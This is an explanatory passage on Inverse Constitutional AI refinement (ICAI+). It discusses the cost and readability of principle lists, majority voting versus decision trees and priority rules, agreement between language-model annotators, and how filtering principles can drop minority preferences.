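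The researchers estimate that all the model calls behind their published results cost about $250, or roughly $7 for each of the 36 lists they built and tested, so money is not much of an obstacle. The larger drawbacks are reduced readability and limits on what the rule can express. The majority vote used 30 principles, while Inverse Constitutional AI usually keeps five, and many of the refined ones contain exceptions. One principle is to prefer concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". People would find it harder to check 30 such sentences than the short list that made written guidance attractive.

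Counting votes also gives a serious fault the same weight as a minor one, and it gives near-duplicate principles extra influence. A decision tree can handle priorities and exceptions, but it needs many endpoints to count votes. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ endpoints to reproduce a majority vote among $d$ principles exactly, when $d$ is odd. For 29 principles, that is 16,384, far too many to read. A priority rule for the same list needs only 59. If the developer limits the tree to a readable size, the tree will therefore tend to use only a few high-ranking principles. This may explain why trees matched fewer labels than the majority vote.

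Even with the rule, a language model acting as annotator still decides whether each principle applies and which answer it favours. Refining the principles barely changed how often two models agreed on these decisions.

The biggest harm to the minority may come from the refinement itself. ICAI+ discarded principles that matched fewer than 55% of the labels on pairs where they applied, or 60% in one set-up, so it would normally drop "give a clear recommendation", which matches only 30%. The higher agreement between executors was therefore measured on lists from which most principles of this kind had already been removed. Nobody has tested whether a majority vote and a language-model judge would agree as often on a list that deliberately keeps both sides of a dispute.

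A developer who wants the guidance to represent both sides would have to add the minority's principle by hand or select principles proportionally, and then write a rule for cases where the principles conflict. The rule might favour a recommendation when the user asks for one, or follow the minority's principle in three of every ten disputed cases. With either rule, the verdict no longer depends on the judge's unstated preferences.
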